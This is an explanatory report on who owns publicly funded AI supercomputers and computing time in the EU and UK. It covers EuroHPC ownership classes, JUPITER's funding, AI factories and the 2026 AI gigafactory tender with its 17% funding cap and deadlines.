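# Government-funded AI computing in Europe and the UK: who owns the chips, and what public shareholdings mean for oversight

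## What can a government own when it pays for AI computing?

AI computing is the processing power used to build and run artificial intelligence systems. Most of it is in large data centres owned by private companies, and the biggest of those companies are American. European governments have long paid for scientific supercomputers. In the 2020s they began to pay for AI computing too, so that domestic researchers, start-ups and public services could use it.

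The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU) is an EU body in Luxembourg that funds and procures supercomputers with its more than thirty member countries. The AI Research Resource (AIRR) is the UK's group of publicly funded AI supercomputers. The Sovereign AI Fund is a £500 million venture fund for British AI firms that the UK government launched in April 2026.

Depending on the programme, a government that pays for AI computing may get a computer, part of one, a number of hours on someone else's computer, an order for chips that do not exist yet, or shares in a company.

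### Chips, supercomputers and a unit for counting them

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI models, which is mostly multiplying large grids of numbers. It does thousands of these calculations at once, while a laptop's central processor handles a wider variety of instructions a few at a time. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), a type of chip first developed for video games, and the American company Nvidia designs most of them.

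The boundary between AI chips and other chips is a little fuzzy. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) set criteria for counting chips that were missing from an existing list. Such a chip had to handle the short number formats common in AI (16 or 8 bits per number), which are imprecise but fast. It also needed circuits dedicated to multiplying grids of numbers and memory fast enough to keep those circuits busy, and someone had to have trained a notable AI model on it.

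A single accelerator chip is far too slow to train a large model, so engineers connect thousands of them with fast networks and split the job across them. The chips must keep exchanging partial results, so the network matters nearly as much as the chips. Pilz and colleagues call such a system an AI supercomputer if it stands on one campus and, when it started operating, had at least 1% of the performance of the world's best AI supercomputer, a threshold that rises every year.

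Training makes a model by having a computer work through a very large body of data and adjust the model's internal numbers until its outputs improve. Inference is using the finished model, for instance to answer a question. Training a large model occupies thousands of closely connected chips on one task, often for weeks. Inference consists of many small requests, which different machines in different places can handle. This difference affects what a government should buy. In the *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), the Starmer government chose purpose-built supercomputers for training and rented cloud services mainly for inference and other work that is easy to divide among machines. Chip designers are also making a growing number of chips only for inference.

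Since chips differ so much in speed, a bare count of them is not very informative. Analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents, after the H100, an Nvidia chip that was for a time the most widely used accelerator. The research organisation Epoch AI gives the method in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, an online database:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of the chip ÷ peak 8-bit operations per second of an H100)

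Google's TPUv7 chip can do about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The total for a machine with several kinds of chip is the sum of the H100-equivalents for each kind. If a chip cannot work with 8-bit numbers, Epoch AI uses its 16-bit speed instead.

The unit measures the chips' theoretical peak performance. It leaves out memory and networking, and two machines with the same score can differ a good deal on a real task. Governments tend to prefer the exaFLOP, a quintillion calculations per second. The same chip can do more 8-bit than 16-bit calculations in a second, so an exaFLOP figure means little unless the reader knows the number format.

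### Why governments began to pay

Cost is the most obvious reason. The most powerful AI supercomputer that Pilz and colleagues could find in March 2025 was Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI. It had 200,000 chips, an estimated hardware cost of $7 billion and a power demand of about 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 households. The hardware cost of the leading machines had roughly doubled every year since 2019. Companies kept up with that growth while public bodies fell behind, and industry's share of the total performance in Pilz and colleagues' dataset rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. These shares are estimates because the dataset covers only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, though its compilers think the overall picture is representative.

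Governments can respond to such prices by pooling money. According to the European Commission's *European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking*, the EuroHPC JU is needed because no European country can develop world-class supercomputers alone.

The UK government admitted in its roadmap that public research computers were "routinely oversubscribed", and that researchers either went elsewhere or scaled back their ambitions. More money does not always solve this quickly, because the chips have been scarce and unevenly spread. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* describes a survey of the large cloud providers' data centres, in which researchers found AI accelerators in only 33 countries, with hardware suitable for training in 24 of them.

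The third worry is how much of the world's AI computing capacity a few companies own. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Google alone had the equivalent of around 5 million H100 chips, about a quarter of the total. In the UK government's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*, ministers gave reliance on a few foreign technology companies as one reason for launching the Sovereign AI Fund, along with jobs and growth. Some researchers also think computing power could be used to oversee AI development.

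An extra publicly funded machine shortens the queue for computing time, whoever designed its chips. But it does much less to reduce dependence on American companies if one of them designed the chips or runs the machine.

### Five ways to spend the money

The oldest method is to buy the whole machine. The public body then owns the hardware and can decide who uses it, when to upgrade it and whether to sell it, unless it has given up those rights by contract. It also pays the running costs. The 2021 regulation that governs the EuroHPC JU defines the total cost of owning a supercomputer as the purchase price plus the cost of operation and maintenance until the owner sells, transfers or scraps it.

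A government's AI supercomputer falls behind the leading machines fairly soon. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, a machine that matches the world's best when it opens would have about 1% of the leading machine's performance five years later. It could still do plenty of useful research, but a government that wants to stay near the front has to keep buying new ones. The UK government warned in mid-2025 that most of its public research computers would reach the end of their lives within 18 months.

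A government can also pay for only part of a machine. The EU has taken this approach for AI gigafactories, which are very large AI computing facilities that consortia of mostly private partners build and run. *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) allows the EU to pay up to 17% of the capital cost of the computing equipment, and one or more member countries must at least match its contribution. The EuroHPC JU then owns the share of the equipment that the EU paid for, for at least five years.

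A 17% share of a supercomputer can't usefully be separated from the rest, so most of its value lies in the rights that the law and the contract attach to it. The EU gets computing time in proportion to its payment. Certain decisions, such as changing the gigafactory's ultimate ownership or removing critical assets from the EU, also need the public funders' approval in advance.

Under the same regulation, the EU may instead spend up to the same amount on guaranteed access time, meaning a share of the machine's computing capacity, without owning any hardware. A long-term commitment to buy access at an agreed price is called an off-take. When the contract ends, the buyer has no equipment to use or sell. A part-owner is slightly better placed, because if the EuroHPC JU transfers its share of the equipment to the consortium, the EU receives the remaining value as further computing time.

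A government that buys computing time, however, does not get stuck with old chips. The operator carries that risk and will presumably charge for it. Renting may well be the better deal for a government that has uneven demand or mostly needs inference. It need not give the government less say, because the regulation gives the approval rights to the public bodies that fund the gigafactory and makes no exception for those that buy computing time instead of hardware.

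A government can also promise to buy chips that are not yet on the market. This promise, called an advance market commitment, gives firms a reason to develop the chips and investors a reason to back those firms. The UK government's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) contains a £150 million commitment of this type for new inference chips, which would go into a future AIRR supercomputer. The state has an obligation to pay, under the contract's conditions, and owns the chips once they are delivered. It never owns any of the company that designed them, so if the design succeeds worldwide, the profits go to the company's shareholders.

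The state must buy shares to receive part of those profits. An equity stake is a claim on a company's value, and it carries any votes, information rights and vetoes that the investment agreement grants. If the company owns a supercomputer, a minority stake gives the state neither ownership of the machine nor a right to run programs on it.

Some holdings are even less direct. The British Business Bank, which the UK government owns, is to invest up to £150 million in a venture fund led by the American investment firm Playground Global. The bank will hold an interest in the fund, which will hold the shares in the chip firms. The Sovereign AI Fund has given several start-ups free time on AIRR machines and obtained a right of first refusal on future investments in some of them. This right gives the state the first chance to invest, so it has value only if the company later raises money and the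 state chooses to take part.

A government can use several of these methods with one company. The UK government wants the Sovereign AI Fund to invest in British chip designers and help prepare their products for use in the AIRR. If that works out, the state will be a firm's shareholder and customer, and will own the finished chips. Its shareholding will then give it a reason to buy from the firm besides the quality of the chips.

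### What "sovereign" can mean

Politicians and salespeople describe nearly all of this spending as "sovereign". Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* covers sovereignty products from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon's cloud division and OpenAI, all of them American companies. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University in Washington, notes that definitions of sovereign AI vary around the world. It argues that governments should think in terms of "partial sovereignty", meaning control over some layers of the technology and dependence on others for the rest.

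Even when applied only to computing hardware, the word "sovereignty" conflates four separate things. Legal ownership is title to the machine. Operation means running it day to day, including monitoring the system, starting and stopping jobs, and making repairs. The right to use it means being allowed to run one's own programs on it. Jurisdiction determines whose laws and courts the company supplying the service must obey. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) draws a similar distinction between legal sovereignty, which covers ownership and compliance, and operational sovereignty, which covers what a state can actually do with the equipment.

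A government can have ownership, operation, use or legal authority without the other three. Suppose an invented country, Arden, buys a supercomputer, places it in a neighbouring country, hires a local company to run it, and leases out all the computing time for five years. Arden then has only ownership. If the neighbour's company owns the machine and sells all its time to car makers, but engineers from Arden's national computing centre run it under contract, Arden has only operation. If Arden rents time on a machine that the company both owns and runs, it has only use. If a private company with its headquarters in Arden owns and runs a data centre abroad and sells all the computing time to foreign customers, Arden has only legal authority, which allows its courts to order the company to hand over records.

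Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI had data centre capacity equal to about 1.7 million H100s. OpenAI owned very little of this capacity. Cloud companies such as Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave owned the chips and rented them out.

Jurisdiction is the easiest of the four to overlook, because it depends on more than where a data centre is located. International law lets a state claim authority over what happens on its territory and over its own nationals abroad, including companies, so two governments can have a claim on the same data centre. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) estimates how often this happens, using public information on the operators' nationalities for 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% of the total by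 investment value. For projects with reported AI uses, the American share of the value was 56%.

The figures are rough. Data collection ended in the third quarter of 2024, investment value is only a proxy for computing capacity, and the researchers could not identify an operator for 53% of the projects, which account for 36% of the value. A legal claim also does not guarantee control. The United States and China both have laws that compel their companies to hand over data wherever they store it, but whether a US order has any effect in a European data centre depends on enforcement, existing agreements between governments and how far the company cooperates.

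The EU has tried to deal with the problem in advance for its gigafactories. The organisation that signs the hosting agreement for a consortium must have its headquarters in the EU and be controlled by people or organisations established there. This rule does not bring the designer of the chips under European law.

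## Who owns the EU's public supercomputers and AI factories?

The EuroHPC JU owns the largest public supercomputers in the EU and co-owns many smaller ones. It is a legal person separate from the EU, so it can buy and sell property and go to court. Its public members are the EU and the Participating States, the countries that have joined and contribute money. These members sit on its Governing Board and make its main decisions, including those on funding. Three industry associations are also members, but the European Commission lists only representatives of the public members on the board.

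The JU's legal mandate runs only until the end of 2033, so a machine it buys in the late 2020s may well outlast the JU.

### Costs, ownership and access time

The European Union's 2021 regulation has different terms for different classes of machine. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)569* defines a high-end supercomputer as one that performs at least one exaFLOP, and a mid-range one as at most ten times slower. It defines an industrial-grade machine as one that is at least mid-range and has tighter security for corporate users.

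In 2024 the EU added a class of supercomputers for AI. The amendment, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2024)29*, defines an AI-optimised supercomputer as one designed primarily for training large general-purpose models and for emerging AI applications, and sets no minimum speed. According to the European Parliament's *EuroHPC initiative for start-ups to boost European leadership in trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the JU could not offer computing power tailored to large-scale AI training under the old rules.

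The table gives the terms for each class. The acceptance test in the table checks whether a newly installed machine meets its specification.

| Class | Legal owner | Most the EU can pay | Most access time the EU can get | When ownership can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-end | EuroHPC JU | 50% of purchase and 50% of running costs | 50% | Five years after the acceptance test, or later |
| AI-optimised | EuroHPC JU | 50% of purchase and 50% of running costs | 50% | Five years after the acceptance test, or later |
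| Quantum | EuroHPC JU | 50% of purchase and 50% of running costs | 50% | Four years after the acceptance test, or later |
| Mid-range | EuroHPC JU and authorities of the host country or countries | 35% of purchase and 35% of running costs | 35% | After full depreciation |
| Industrial-grade | EuroHPC JU, alone or with private partners | 35% of purchase, no running costs | 35% | Four years after the acceptance test, or later |

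The percentages are ceilings. The EU's share of access time matches its share of the total cost, so if it pays €40 million towards a €100 million high-end machine, it gets 40% of the time. The host country gets the rest, or several countries can form a hosting consortium and divide it among themselves.

The EU's share of time on an industrial-grade machine depends only on its share of the purchase price. The private partners pay for all the electricity and maintenance. If a machine costs €100 million to buy and €60 million to run, the EU can pay €35 million and get 35% of the time, although it has paid only 22% of the total cost.

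For the other classes, the host country or consortium pays all costs the EU does not cover, including the remaining running costs, until ownership transfers or the machine is retired. Candidate hosts must prove this commitment when they apply.

Once the minimum period is over, the Governing Board can transfer a high-end or AI-optimised machine to its host, sell it to someone else or scrap it. A host that takes it over pays the JU the machine's remaining value. If the board scraps it, the JU and the host split the cost equally. With a mid-range machine, the JU's part must go to the host after full depreciation, when the remaining value is probably small.

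The EU never pays more than half the cost of a machine, but the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (JU) owns the machines outright in three of the five classes. In return for its money, the host country gets access time and the possibility of taking over the machine when it is old.

### Hosting entities and their contracts

The regulation obliges the JU to entrust the running of each machine to a hosting entity in an EU member state, typically a national supercomputing centre. The Governing Board chooses the host after an open call, and the JU and the host sign a hosting agreement before the JU starts to buy the machine. EU law governs the agreement, with the host country's law filling any gaps, and disputes go to the Court of Justice of the EU.

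The EuroHPC JU's *Hosting Agreement* (2023), a model contract for mid-range machines, requires the host to operate the computer on the JU's behalf and apply the JU's rules to the EU's share of access time. The host must report on agreed performance indicators, tell the JU about incidents without delay and provide any information the JU needs for its duties. It must also keep the machine functionally separate from the national computers on the site, and physically separate as far as possible. The JU reimburses the EU's part of the running costs through a separate grant.

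The JU therefore has a broad contractual right to information, but the people who monitor the system day to day work for the host. The regulation also exempts the JU from liability for damage caused by how the host runs the machine.

### JUPITER as an example

JUPITER, at Forschungszentrum Jülich, a research centre in western Germany, is the first European supercomputer to reach one exaFLOP. According to the EuroHPC JU's *JUPITER* (2025), it has about 24,000 Nvidia chips. Each contains an H100-generation GPU, so the machine has roughly 24,000 H100-equivalents, about half a percent of the number Epoch AI estimates for Google.

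The one exaFLOP figure is for the 64-bit calculations used in traditional scientific computing. The same machine can reach 80 exaFLOPs in 8-bit calculations on grids of numbers with many zeros.

The December 2022 hosting agreement for JUPITER came with a maximum budget of €500 million (European Commission, *Hosting agreement signed for Europe's first exascale Supercomputer*, 2022). The EU was to pay half, up to €250 million. The German federal research ministry and the Ministry of Culture and Science of the state of North Rhine-Westphalia were each to pay a quarter, up to €125 million. When JUPITER opened in September 2025, the state ministry (2025) still put the total at about €500 million.

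The EuroHPC JU's *Procurement contract for JUPITER, the first European exascale supercomputer, is signed* (2023) gives a much lower figure, €273 million. This covers only acquisition, delivery, installation and maintenance, under a contract with a consortium of two European companies, Eviden and ParTec. The other €227 million or so, almost half the total, presumably goes on electricity, staff and other running costs.

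The JU owns all of JUPITER. The Jülich Supercomputing Centre, part of the research centre, operates it. The supercomputing centre's slides (Jülich Supercomputing Centre, 2025) list it as the hosting entity on behalf of the Gauss Centre for Supercomputing, an alliance of Germany's three national computing centres.

According to the Jülich Supercomputing Centre's *Current Status and Future Directions* (2024), the Gauss Centre allocates half of the access time through peer review in Germany, and the JU governs a similar process for the other half. Each half is equivalent to running 12,000 of the chips around the clock.

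Germany paid for half of JUPITER and controls the allocation of half its computing time, but the JU owns the whole machine. This makes little difference to researchers in Germany until about 2030, when the five-year minimum runs out and the Governing Board can decide whether to give the machine to Jülich, sell it or scrap it. By then, JUPITER will be far behind the leading AI systems.

Shared funding may also have delayed companies' access. TechCentral.ie's *Red tape and complex funding model leave Germany's Jupiter supercomputer underused* (2026) relays reporting by the German newspaper *Handelsblatt* that companies could not use JUPITER for several months after it opened. The funders disagreed about who should pay the high cost of training large models. Tilde, a language technology company from outside Germany, got access through the EU-wide route, while German start-ups were limited to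 the national one.

This account is second-hand, and it also mentions cooling and power problems and a shortage of GPU specialists, so it is hard to tell how much of the delay came from the funding arrangement.

### Other EuroHPC machines

The JU's other large machines have a similar ownership structure. LUMI, Leonardo and MareNostrum 5 date from an earlier regulation, adopted in 2018, which also capped the EU's share at half and made the JU the owner. Alice Recoque will be Europe's second exascale machine and is due in 2027, according to the EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). Greece co-owns Daedalus because it is a mid-range machine.

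| Machine | Country | Operator | Legal owner | EU's maximum share of cost and time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUMI | Finland | CSC, the national computing centre | EuroHPC JU | 50% |
| Leonardo | Italy | Cineca, a university consortium | EuroHPC JU | 50% |
| MareNostrum 5 | Spain | Barcelona Supercomputing Center | EuroHPC JU | 50% |
| Alice Recoque | France | CEA, the atomic energy commission | EuroHPC JU | 50% |
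| Daedalus | Greece | GRNET, the national research network | EuroHPC JU and Greece | 35% |

### What an AI factory adds

An AI factory is a EuroHPC supercomputer suited to AI, together with its support services. The JU was overseeing 13 in September 2025 and chose six more that October, bringing the total to 19.

An AI factory can use an existing building and either a new or an existing computer. The JU can buy an AI-optimised machine for it or add AI chips to an existing one. A current host can also apply with the supercomputer it already has, if it can show that the machine is powerful enough to train large general-purpose models.

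The services include help with algorithms, testing and evaluating models, and adapting programs to run on many chips at once. A host with an AI-optimised machine must set up a single point of contact for users. The 2024 amendment counts these services as running costs, so the EU can also pay up to half of their cost.

Most of the computing power at Jülich predates the AI factory, whose funding mainly makes the existing supercomputer, JUPITER, easier for companies to use. heise online's *JUPITER* reports that the project will add a third computing module, with €55 million from the JU, the federal research ministry and the science ministries of North Rhine-Westphalia and Hesse. That is about 11% of JUPITER's own budget. According to JARA's *Europe's AI Booster*, a module called JARVIS handles inference and gives users quicker access to AI models through the cloud. Start-ups and other companies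 can train their models on JUPITER itself.

An AI factory's hardware belongs to whoever owns the supercomputer. The JU owns a new AI-optimised machine outright. An upgrade, however, is owned in the same way as the original machine, so new chips in a co-owned machine also have two owners. The EU pays the same percentage of the upgrade's cost as it paid for the original machine, and receives extra access time in proportion.

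The 2024 amendment removed three limits on supercomputer upgrades. The 2021 regulation had allowed only one upgrade per machine, costing no more than 30% of the original purchase price, and had limited the EU's total spending on upgrades to €150 million.

The largest AI factories will have at most about 25,000 advanced AI chips. In a 2025 proposal published by the Council of the European Union, the Commission considered this enough only for mid-range AI models, which was its main argument for the much larger AI gigafactories.

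### What matching means for countries that can pay less

The EU pays only part of the cost of each machine, so host countries that spend more can get more EU money. A country that commits €250 million to an AI-optimised supercomputer can get another €250 million from the EU, while one that can afford only €20 million gets at most €20 million. The EU pays a smaller share of mid-range machines, so a host that pays €65 million gets no more than €35 million. The regulation has no higher rate for poorer countries, although they may be able to add funds from other EU programmes.

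The 2024 amendment helped smaller countries in one respect. Before it, a conventional supercomputer had to reach one exaFLOP to qualify for the 50% rate, so most of these countries could not get that rate. An AI-optimised machine now qualifies at any speed if its main purpose is to train large models or run new AI applications.

The matching requirement also applies to the JU's budget as a whole. The Council of the European Union's 2026 regulation raised the EU's maximum contribution from €3.08 billion to €4.12 billion, on condition that the Participating States together contribute at least as much as the EU. They decide among themselves how to divide their part, so a small country need not pay as much as Germany.

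A country can save money by joining a hosting consortium. The EU paid half of LUMI's cost, and Finland shared the other half with other countries, which received access time in return. However, most of the local jobs and expertise probably stay where the machine is.

Researchers and companies in a country that hosts no machines can still apply for the EU's share of time on machines elsewhere, just as users in host countries can. If they are turned down, they have no national share to use instead.

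The 2026 regulation let member states pay their national contributions to supercomputers and AI factories with unspent EU money from the Recovery and Resilience Facility, the EU's programme for rebuilding economies after the pandemic. They had to transfer the funds to the JU by 31 August 2026. This made matching easier only for countries that still had money left in their recovery plans.

Host countries may lend the JU some of their own access time, which the JU must use mainly for start-ups and small companies. The loan does not count towards what the country owes the JU, so host countries have little financial incentive to offer one.

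### A seal for nationally funded machines

Some member states build advanced computers without money from the JU. Since January 2026 they have been able to ask the JU for the EuroHPC AI and Compute Infrastructure Seal, a label that brings a national machine into the European network without changing who owns it.

The country can pay for the machine from recovery funds, EU regional funds or another funding programme. It may ask the JU to manage and pay out the money on its behalf, but the JU contributes none of its own. Once a machine has the seal, the JU must federate it with the EuroHPC machines, connecting them so that users can work across several sites. The 2021 regulation already included plans for a common platform with a single access point for the computing services the JU manages.

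The country does not have to give up any computing time in return. If it chooses to offer some, the JU manages that time as part of the EU's share, and again it does not count as a financial contribution from the country. The seal could suit a country that wants to keep full ownership, or one that already hosts a large EuroHPC machine and would normally have to wait five years before applying for another of the same kind.

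To get the seal under the Council of the European Union's 2026 regulation, a machine must be at least as powerful as "any of the established EuroHPC supercomputers". This standard is unclear. If "any" means the slowest one, a fairly modest national computer could qualify. If it means all of them, the machine would have to match JUPITER, which very few countries could afford to do on their own.

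## Does public money buy chips or computing time in an AI gigafactory?

Public money buys computing time. EU law allows the EU to pay for part of a gigafactory's hardware and own that part, but the EuroHPC JU's first call for tenders, published on 30 July 2026, offers only long-term purchases of access time. The winning consortia will therefore own all the chips. By contrast, the JU owns all of JUPITER, although the EU pays at most half the cost.

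An AI gigafactory has to handle every stage in the life of a very large AI model, from development to serving many users at once. It needs at least three to four times the computing capacity of JUPITER, which has about 24,000 H100-equivalents.

### Two forms of support in the law

Most of the rules are in Article 12b, which the Council of the European Union added to the EuroHPC regulation in January 2026. The gigafactory must be in an EU country. A consortium builds and runs it, either as a group of organisations linked by a contract or as a new company they set up together. Suppliers of computing equipment may be members.

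The EU can either pay up to 17% of the capital cost of the computing equipment (IT CAPEX) or buy access time of the same value. Either arrangement lasts at least five years. The Participating States must contribute at least as much as the EU, and the consortium pays for everything else, including all running costs.

A funder gets computing time in proportion to what it pays, whether it pays for equipment or for access time. A funder that pays for 17% of the equipment gets 17% of the computing time, and the consortium covers the electricity and staff. A funder that buys access time gets twice as many hours if it spends twice as much, but its share of the machine's total computing time depends on the price per hour.

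Before the call, the EuroHPC JU published answers to questions about how it would make the two forms of funding equivalent. Money for hardware would arrive upfront, while payments for access time would be spread over about five years, the usual period for writing off such equipment. Because later payments are worth less to a consortium that has to borrow in the meantime, the JU would raise their total to reflect the project's cost of capital, the return that lenders and investors require. At 8% a year, for example, five yearly payments of about €50 million are worth the same as €200 million upfront.

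At that stage the JU planned to let each consortium choose between the two forms, but the July call dropped the choice. The JU could still own some of a gigafactory's chips, because the regulation allows an existing AI factory to grow into a gigafactory. In that case, the EU's earlier spending on the AI factory counts towards the 17%, and the JU owns the corresponding part of the equipment.

### What the July 2026 call buys

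The EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) limit the public role to "strategic anchor customer", a large early buyer whose commitment helps the consortium raise private money. The JU puts the cost of a gigafactory at €4–5 billion or more.

The consortium has up to 18 months after signing to get the first phase running, at its own expense. The public buyers start paying once the machine has passed a technical audit, and they pay in instalments for five years.

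The JU divides the services for public buyers into layers. Layer 1 is managed access to the hardware for experts who bring their own software. Layer 2 adds a ready-made environment for building and training models. Layer 3 consists of finished services, such as AI models that the operator hosts, or tools for translation and document analysis. At first, the public buyers will split their computing time equally between layers 2 and 3 in the smaller gigafactories, and 60/40 in the larger ones. They can use some of the layer 2 time for plain hardware access, but at the layer 2 price. A good part of the public money will therefore pay for software and support.

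Bidders quote an hourly price per chip for each chip type and each of these two layers, and these prices are fixed for the whole contract. If the gigafactory later expands, the price per unit of performance must not rise.

### Two lots and two phases

The call has one lot for medium-sized gigafactories and another for large ones. In both, the first phase has firm funding, but the expansion that follows depends on the next EU budget.

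| | Lot 1 (medium) | Lot 2 (large) |
|---|---|---|
| Planned number of gigafactories | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum H100-equivalents in phase 1 | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum H100-equivalents in phase 2 | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money per gigafactory in phase 1 | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU money per gigafactory in phase 2 | up to €400 million | up to €800 million |
| EU money for the whole lot | up to €2 billion | up to €3 billion |
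| EU money plus equal national money | up to €4 billion | up to €6 billion |

The two lots total €10 billion, the figure in most news reports. Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories* reports that the Commission also hopes to attract at least €20 billion in private investment.

Only about a fifth of the €10 billion is firm, made up of €1 billion from the EU's 2021–2027 budget and at least as much from the member states. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, made a similar point about the EU's share when the call opened. The other €4 billion from the EU depends on whether the 2028–2034 budget is adopted, whether a successor to the EuroHPC JU is created, and how the consortia perform in phase 1.

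The committed money buys time on machines that do not yet meet the EU's standard for a gigafactory. A Lot 1 machine can begin with 25,000 H100-equivalents, hardly more than JUPITER has. The minimum across all seven projects is 220,000 H100-equivalents in phase 1 and 600,000 in phase 2. The phase 2 minimum is about an eighth of what Epoch AI estimates Google owned at the end of 2025. Consortia may build more than the minimum, but they get no extra EU money for it.

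The call uses its own method for converting chips into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI compares only peak 8-bit speeds, while the JU also takes account of memory. For each number format, a chip's score is

score = 1 ÷ (1/C + 1/M)

where C is the number of operations per second that the chip can sustain, and M is the number that its memory can keep supplied with data. A chip with a C and an M of 1,000 scores 500. One with a C of 2,000 and an M of 500 scores only 400, because it spends much of its time waiting for data. The JU takes a weighted sum of the scores for formats between 4 and 32 bits and divides it by the H100's total. A chip with a result of 4 counts as four H100s, so a consortium would need 10,000 of them for phase 1 of Lot 2.

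### How the 17% cap works

The sums in the table are maximums. In phase 1 of Lot 2, the EU pays €200 million or 17% of the IT CAPEX, whichever is lower. To get the full amount, a consortium must spend at least this much on computing equipment:

€200 million ÷ 0.17 ≈ €1.18 billion

If IT CAPEX is only €1 billion, the EU pays €170 million. The Participating States must at least match the EU's contribution. If they match it exactly, the public pays 34% of the IT CAPEX, or €400 million out of €1.18 billion. For Lot 1, the threshold equivalent to €1.18 billion is about €590 million.

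IT CAPEX includes the chips, storage, networks, racks, dedicated cooling and the software needed to start the service. It leaves out the building, general utilities, site preparation and running costs. The public share of a gigafactory's full cost is therefore well below 34%.

The cap also makes the €10 billion total hard to reach. With public money at 34%, the seven gigafactories would have to spend about €29 billion on computing equipment alone, while the Commission expects a little over €30 billion of investment altogether. A Lot 2 project would need about €5.9 billion of equipment to collect the EU's full €1 billion, which is more than the €4–5 billion that the JU gives as a minimum for a whole gigafactory. Unless the projects cost much more than that minimum, the public contribution will be less than €10 billion.

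The EU's share of the computing time is harder to estimate. Suppose a Lot 2 consortium spends €1.18 billion on exactly 40,000 H100-equivalents. Over five years, those chips would provide about 1.75 billion chip-hours. If the EU had paid for 17% of the hardware, it would get 17% of those hours, or about 298 million. To buy as many for €200 million, it would need a price of about €0.67 per chip-hour. That price would have to cover the consortium's electricity, staff and software as well as the chips.

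At a hypothetical price of €2 per chip-hour, the EU would get 100 million chip-hours, less than 6% of the machine's capacity. Nobody will know the real prices until the consortia have bid, and the JU wants large discounts in return for its long commitment. But the EU could easily spend an amount equal to 17% of the hardware cost and get a much smaller percentage of the computing time.

### Why member states have no say in choosing the winners

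EU law generally forbids member states to give state aid, which is public money that favours particular companies, unless the Commission approves it. The rules apply to support that is attributable to a member state (lawyers call this "imputability"), so they normally do not cover money that the EU awards on its own authority.

Gigafactories are a difficult case because at least half of the public money is national. The EuroHPC JU therefore keeps national governments out of the selection. A state has to commit its money in advance to whichever consortium wins on its territory. It has no role in the evaluation and should not discuss a future bid with a particular consortium. According to the JU, a state could not even restrict its offer to projects in a single country, since this would give it some control over who receives the money.

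A state's commitment is binding only if a project in that state wins. If none does, the state may still buy computing time from a gigafactory elsewhere. States can also combine their contributions. For example, one could provide €120 million and another €80 million to match the EU's €200 million for a Lot 2 project.

If the states offer more than the EU pays, they normally have to reduce their contributions to the EU's level. They can spend the extra money on more computing time, but state aid rules then apply to that money.

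The member states introduced the joint purchase while negotiating the regulation. A note from the Council of the European Union lists it among the main changes to the Commission's proposal and gives compliance with the EU's financial rules as the reason. Buying at a competitive price probably also helps with state aid rules, because it looks more like an ordinary purchase than a subsidy.

The separation between states and winners is incomplete. Independent experts assess the bids and a financial institution checks the business plans, but the JU's Governing Board, where the Participating States have seats, makes the award. For full separation, the states' representatives would have to approve the result without influencing it.

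Spain is a more awkward case because the state could be both a part-owner and a customer of the gigafactory. The Spanish bidding consortium includes the state company SETT and the Catalan regional government, together with Telefónica, the construction group ACS, Banco Santander and the software company Multiverse Computing, according to Economía Digital's *La candidatura española para la gigafactoría europea de IA* (2026). Public bodies are allowed to join consortia. If this one wins, the state could own its share through SETT, which would give it an interest in the gigafactory's success that a state that only pays doesn't have.

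### Signatories, deadlines and likely bidders

Eighteen member states had signed the joint procurement agreement when the call opened. Balkan Green Energy News' *EU opens AI Gigafactories call* lists all the Nordic and Baltic members (Sweden, Denmark, Finland, Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia), Spain, Italy, Portugal, Greece and Croatia in southern Europe, Poland, Hungary, Czechia and Slovakia in central Europe, and France, Germany and Ireland. The Netherlands, Belgium and Austria are among the nine that had not signed. According to the EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), gigafactories are expected in at least seven countries, so many of the signatories will probably not host one.

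In October 2026, the JU moved the deadline for bids from 12 November to 3 December after receiving none, as Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported. The lack of bids is weak evidence about companies' interest, since they still had three weeks left before the original deadline and large bids tend to arrive late.

On 5 November the EuroHPC JU gave Lot 1 a separate deadline of 4 February 2027. *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) explains that member states needed time to finish their budget procedures and submit their financial commitments. National money was supposed to be in place before the bidding because consortia need to know how much is available in each country.

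The JU then extended the Lot 2 deadline again, to 30 December 2026. It wanted to give bidders more time to prepare, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026). So the competition did not close for either lot on 3 December, and there is no list of bidders yet.

A few organisations have announced plans to bid. The Spanish consortium is aiming for Lot 2, and El Plural's *Bruselas retrasa hasta el 30 de diciembre las candidaturas para sus gigafactorías* (2026) presents the latest delay as useful extra time for it. The German cloud provider Polarise (2026) intends to bid as part of a consortium. The Czech telecommunications company České Radiokomunikace also intends to bid as part of a consortium to build one of the seven gigafactories, although Novinky.cz's *Čekání na AI gigafactory se protáhne. Brusel posunul termín* (2026) doesn't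 mention any partners.

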